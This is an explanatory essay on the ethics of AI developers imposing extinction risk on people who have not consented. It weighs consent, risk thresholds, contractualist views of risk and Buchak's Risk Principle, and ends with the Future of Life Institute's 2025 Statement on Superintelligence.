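When AI companies choose whether to race or pause, they choose how much risk everyone else will bear. People usually have more freedom to risk their own lives than the lives of others. A bus driver may not expose passengers to the danger that a mountain climber may choose to face. So someone who would accept a 5 percent risk of death for the benefits of AI can still think it wrong for a company to impose that risk on others.

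### The argument from consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, but says that Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

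The simplest version of the argument has three premises:

1. Developing ever more powerful AI exposes everyone to a considerable risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a considerable risk of death without their consent.
3. Almost nobody has consented to the risk from AI.

If all three are true, the developers are acting wrongly.

People who think AI is fairly safe will dispute the size of the risk. Häggström puts it well into double-digit percentages, but he admits that no reliable estimates exist and says developers should have to show that the risk is small. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a median estimate of 0.12 percent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a risk of that size would mean about 10 million deaths on average. People can therefore doubt most warnings about AI and still accept that the risk is considerable.

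Häggström also argues that the larger stakes make restraint more important for Altman than for the driver. Whether they do depends on the benefits as well as the losses. Five minutes is about a four-millionth of the 40 years an average passenger has left, so the go-ahead rule allows a risk of only about 1 in 4 million. If a chatbot saved everyone an hour a day for a year, the rule would allow a risk of about 1 in 1,000. For 20 extra years of life, as calculated earlier, it would allow 33 percent. The taxi case is good evidence that people should not risk their lives for almost nothing, but it provides little evidence about how much risk a large benefit would justify.

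Consent matters even when a risk is worth taking. For example, a driver should not attempt a jump if the passengers refuse. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, which the patient chooses, but it would be more like operating on everyone because some people had agreed.

### A veto, a threshold or a fair exchange

Nobody could live by a rule that required consent to every risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He also discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection to applying informed consent, a rule from medicine, to large engineering projects. If each person had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead. Any weaker rule would deny some people the right to opt out, so Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent.

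Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks developers need this consent even if they avoid a catastrophe, because successful AI would transform work and the rest of society. But an election lets a majority accept a risk on behalf of a minority, so it does not satisfy the premise that each person must consent.

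One way to repair the premise is to set a threshold below which a risk needs no consent. Häggström would not object to a risk of 1 in 10³⁰. He is less sure about one in a million, which would mean 8,000 deaths on average, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He doesn't name his threshold but says it is far below the present risk. UK regulators can tolerate a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 10,000 from a nuclear plant without asking each neighbour.

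Like the monthly cap described earlier, a risk threshold for each product would not limit the total risk. If every new model carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. People who agreed to the first release would not have agreed to that total risk.

Another repair, proposed by Hansson, is to let people impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since drivers endanger one another but nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI would meet it only if its benefits reached the people who bear its risks. A farmer who gained nothing from AI would face the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company.

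Compensation can make an exchange fairer, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat it as part of what justifies risky activities. After extinction there would be nobody to compensate, so developers would have to pay in advance. At the $10 million value of an American life that Jones uses, compensation for a 1 percent risk of death would be $100,000 a person. The total for the United States would be about $34 trillion, roughly what the country produces in a year. Developers could argue that cures and cheaper goods would be worth that much, but people would receive those benefits only if the gamble succeeded.

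### Judging a risk by prospects or by results

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, whether or not the people affected have actually consented. Each person's complaint counts separately, so contractualists do not add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

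Contractualists disagree about how to apply this test to risks. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

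Scanlon originally judged a risk by how people actually fare, which philosophers call the ex post view. On this view the doctors should use the paralysing vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick takes the ex ante view, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine gives every child a prospect of 9.99 instead of 8, so the doctors can tell each family that they chose what was best for their child. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

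Frick's view favours fast AI development more than the consent argument suggests. Suppose developers can launch now with a 5 percent risk of killing everyone, or wait ten years and launch with a 0.5 percent risk. If the launch succeeds, everyone then alive gains 20 years of life. The table gives the expected years of life for two people, assuming the healthy one is certain to survive the wait.

| | Launch now | Wait ten years | Better option |
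|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person with 60 years left | 76.0 | 79.7 | Waiting, by 3.7 years |
| Patient with 2 years left | 20.9 | 2.0 | Launching, by 18.9 years |

The patient's complaint against waiting is about five times as strong as the healthy person's complaint against launching. Contractualists do not add complaints together, so a single such patient would justify an immediate launch even if everyone else were healthy, a conclusion that few people who object to imposed risks would accept.

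The patient's complaint is still hard to dismiss. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* describes a similar problem for donors who move money from preventing malaria to reducing existential risk. They would have to justify the decision to a desperately poor person whose child may die because of it. Supporters of a pause can reply that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than withholding a possible cure. That distinction gives the healthy person's complaint extra weight, but the patient will reasonably ask why it should outweigh 19 years of life.

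Rüger objects that the ex ante view depends too heavily on knowing who will be harmed. In one of his cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either kill Zeta, whose box is weak, or injure the other 25. Each injury would lower the value of a person's life from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and anyone might be in the weak one, the expected value of each hostage's life is 9.62 if the villain kills the person in the weak box and 9.52 if the villain injures the others. The ex ante view now favours the killing, even though each option would harm the same number of people, and just as badly, as before.

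AI raises the same difficulty. A patient with a diagnosis has a strong complaint against delay. A healthy person who will die in an accident next year would lose as much but has a weaker complaint, because nobody can predict the accident. If nobody knew who was ill, everyone would have the same prospects, and waiting would be better for everyone unless more than 16 percent of people were patients like the one in the table.

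The ex post view, which Rüger prefers in an amended form, is hard to apply to extinction. The riskier vaccine is almost certain to kill some children, so their complaints count. But a 5 percent risk of extinction leaves a 95 percent chance that nobody will have such a complaint. Ignoring the catastrophe because it is unlikely would permit enormous risks, but counting every possible harm in full would forbid ordinary acts such as crossing the street. Contractualists therefore need a way to discount unlikely harms, which the ex post view does not provide on its own.

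### Choosing for people with different attitudes to risk

Even people who agree on the harms and benefits may have different attitudes to risk, but a decision about AI applies to all of them. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, begins with a smaller decision. An acquaintance has shoulder pain that is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. Buchak thinks someone could reasonably choose heat for their own shoulder, but should choose ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk they don't know.

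Buchak draws a rule from such cases that she calls the Risk Principle. Someone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Never leaving home for fear of an accident, for example, would not count as reasonable. Buchak favors caution because people need a stronger justification for a choice that left them badly off than for one that deprived them of an extra benefit.

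Buchak does not think a majority's willingness to take a risk is enough to justify taking it on a stranger's behalf. If most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy it for a stranger, but she would not take a risk for a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse it.

Buchak extends the rule to society with a thought experiment that John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi made famous. In it, people choose social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi assumed that they would think themselves equally likely to be anyone and maximise expected utility, which gives everyone's interests equal weight. Buchak keeps the equal chances but assumes that people take the most cautious attitude to risk that is reasonable, so they give more weight to the interests of the worse off.

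This caution does not always favour delay. In the example of the patient and the healthy person, Harsanyi's rule favours launching now only if more than 16 percent of people are patients, and Buchak's rule only if more than about 15 percent are. Her rule gives extra weight to extinction, but also to the patients who would die during the wait, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Buchak's own argument covers only social arrangements whose results are certain. Applying it to AI means extending it to uncertain ones, and *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that this extension can lead to choices that go against everyone's preferences. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), rejects the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

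Others would base the choice on people's actual attitudes to risk. Pettigrew proposes averaging these attitudes, with more weight for cautious people. Mogensen replies that a group average can permit a choice that every affected person would reject for themselves, and so fail to respect their attitudes. He also doubts that respect for people's attitudes can guide choices about the distant future. A person who will exist only if humanity survives has no level of welfare if humanity dies out, so we cannot work out whether the gamble is good for them.

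### A population that is evenly divided

Suppose everyone in a population considers a catastrophe 19 times as bad as success would be good, and they differ only in their attitude to risk. Half of them maximise expected utility, so they would accept up to a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The other half give so much extra weight to the worst outcome that the most they would accept is just under 1 percent.

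| Rule | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | 5% |
| Average the two cutoffs | 3% |
| Use the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable | 2.0% |
| Average the two risk functions | 1.7% |
| Average them, with double weight for the cautious half | 1.4% |
| Follow the cautious half | Just under 1% |

All the rules permit a risk of 0.5 percent and forbid one of 6 percent. At 4 percent, only someone who maximises expected utility would go ahead. Following the median attitude gives no answer, because any figure between the two cutoffs has half the population on each side.

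Buchak's principle does not fully settle this case, because it covers choices for one person and no single choice can follow the attitudes of both halves. Her remark about minorities suggests following the cautious half. But if their risk function is a power of the probability, its exponent must be above 5, about twice the highest she considers reasonable. She leaves open whether to defer to people whose attitude is unreasonable. If the cautious half are unreasonable and we need not defer to them, the limit is 2 percent.

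The cautious half may have other reasons to refuse the risk. If they give no extra weight to bad outcomes but consider the catastrophe 99 times as bad as success is good, maximising the population's total expected utility gives a limit of 1.7 percent instead of 5. If they agree with the other half about how bad the catastrophe would be but expect only a fifth as much benefit from AI, the limit is 3.1 percent. A government that wanted to maximise expected utility would therefore need to know why people refuse a risk as well as how many do.

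### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, made public support a condition for developing superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on development until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy ...". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The institute announced more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the number later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

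The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll of Americans that the institute released with the Statement. Only 5 percent supported the existing unregulated development, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that figure, because someone can want more regulation without opposing a race.

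Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and that the institute had. But the institute had asked only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's population. Extinction would affect everyone, so even overwhelming support in one country would not mean that the rest of the world had consented. The Statement does not specify whose support counts or how much is enough. In the evenly divided population, a few votes would decide whether a majority approved.

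A majority also cannot consent for a minority. If 64 percent of people came to support superintelligence, the other 36 percent would still bear its risks. Governments often impose risks on people who disagree, including when they go to war, so this is not a decisive objection to a vote. A public decision would still have a better claim to legitimacy than one made by a few executives.

The Statement requires public support for ending the prohibition but not for starting or continuing it, so the prohibition would stay in place if the public were undecided. The patient with two years left would be harmed by the delay without having agreed to it. Supporters can answer that the prohibition covers only superintelligence, and many signatories want companies to build controllable AI tools for medicine. The harm to the patient then depends on whether such tools could find the same cures in time.

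The public may also judge the risk badly, or change its mind after an advertising campaign. The Statement requires scientific consensus as well as public support, which guards against premature enthusiasm but not against unfounded fear. The public could still refuse a system that scientists had good reason to think safe.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the demand for scientific consensus but not the demand for public support. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence was safe, the Statement would still prohibit it until the public wanted it. Whatever their tolerance for risk, people might refuse because they expected to lose their jobs or did not want machines to run society.
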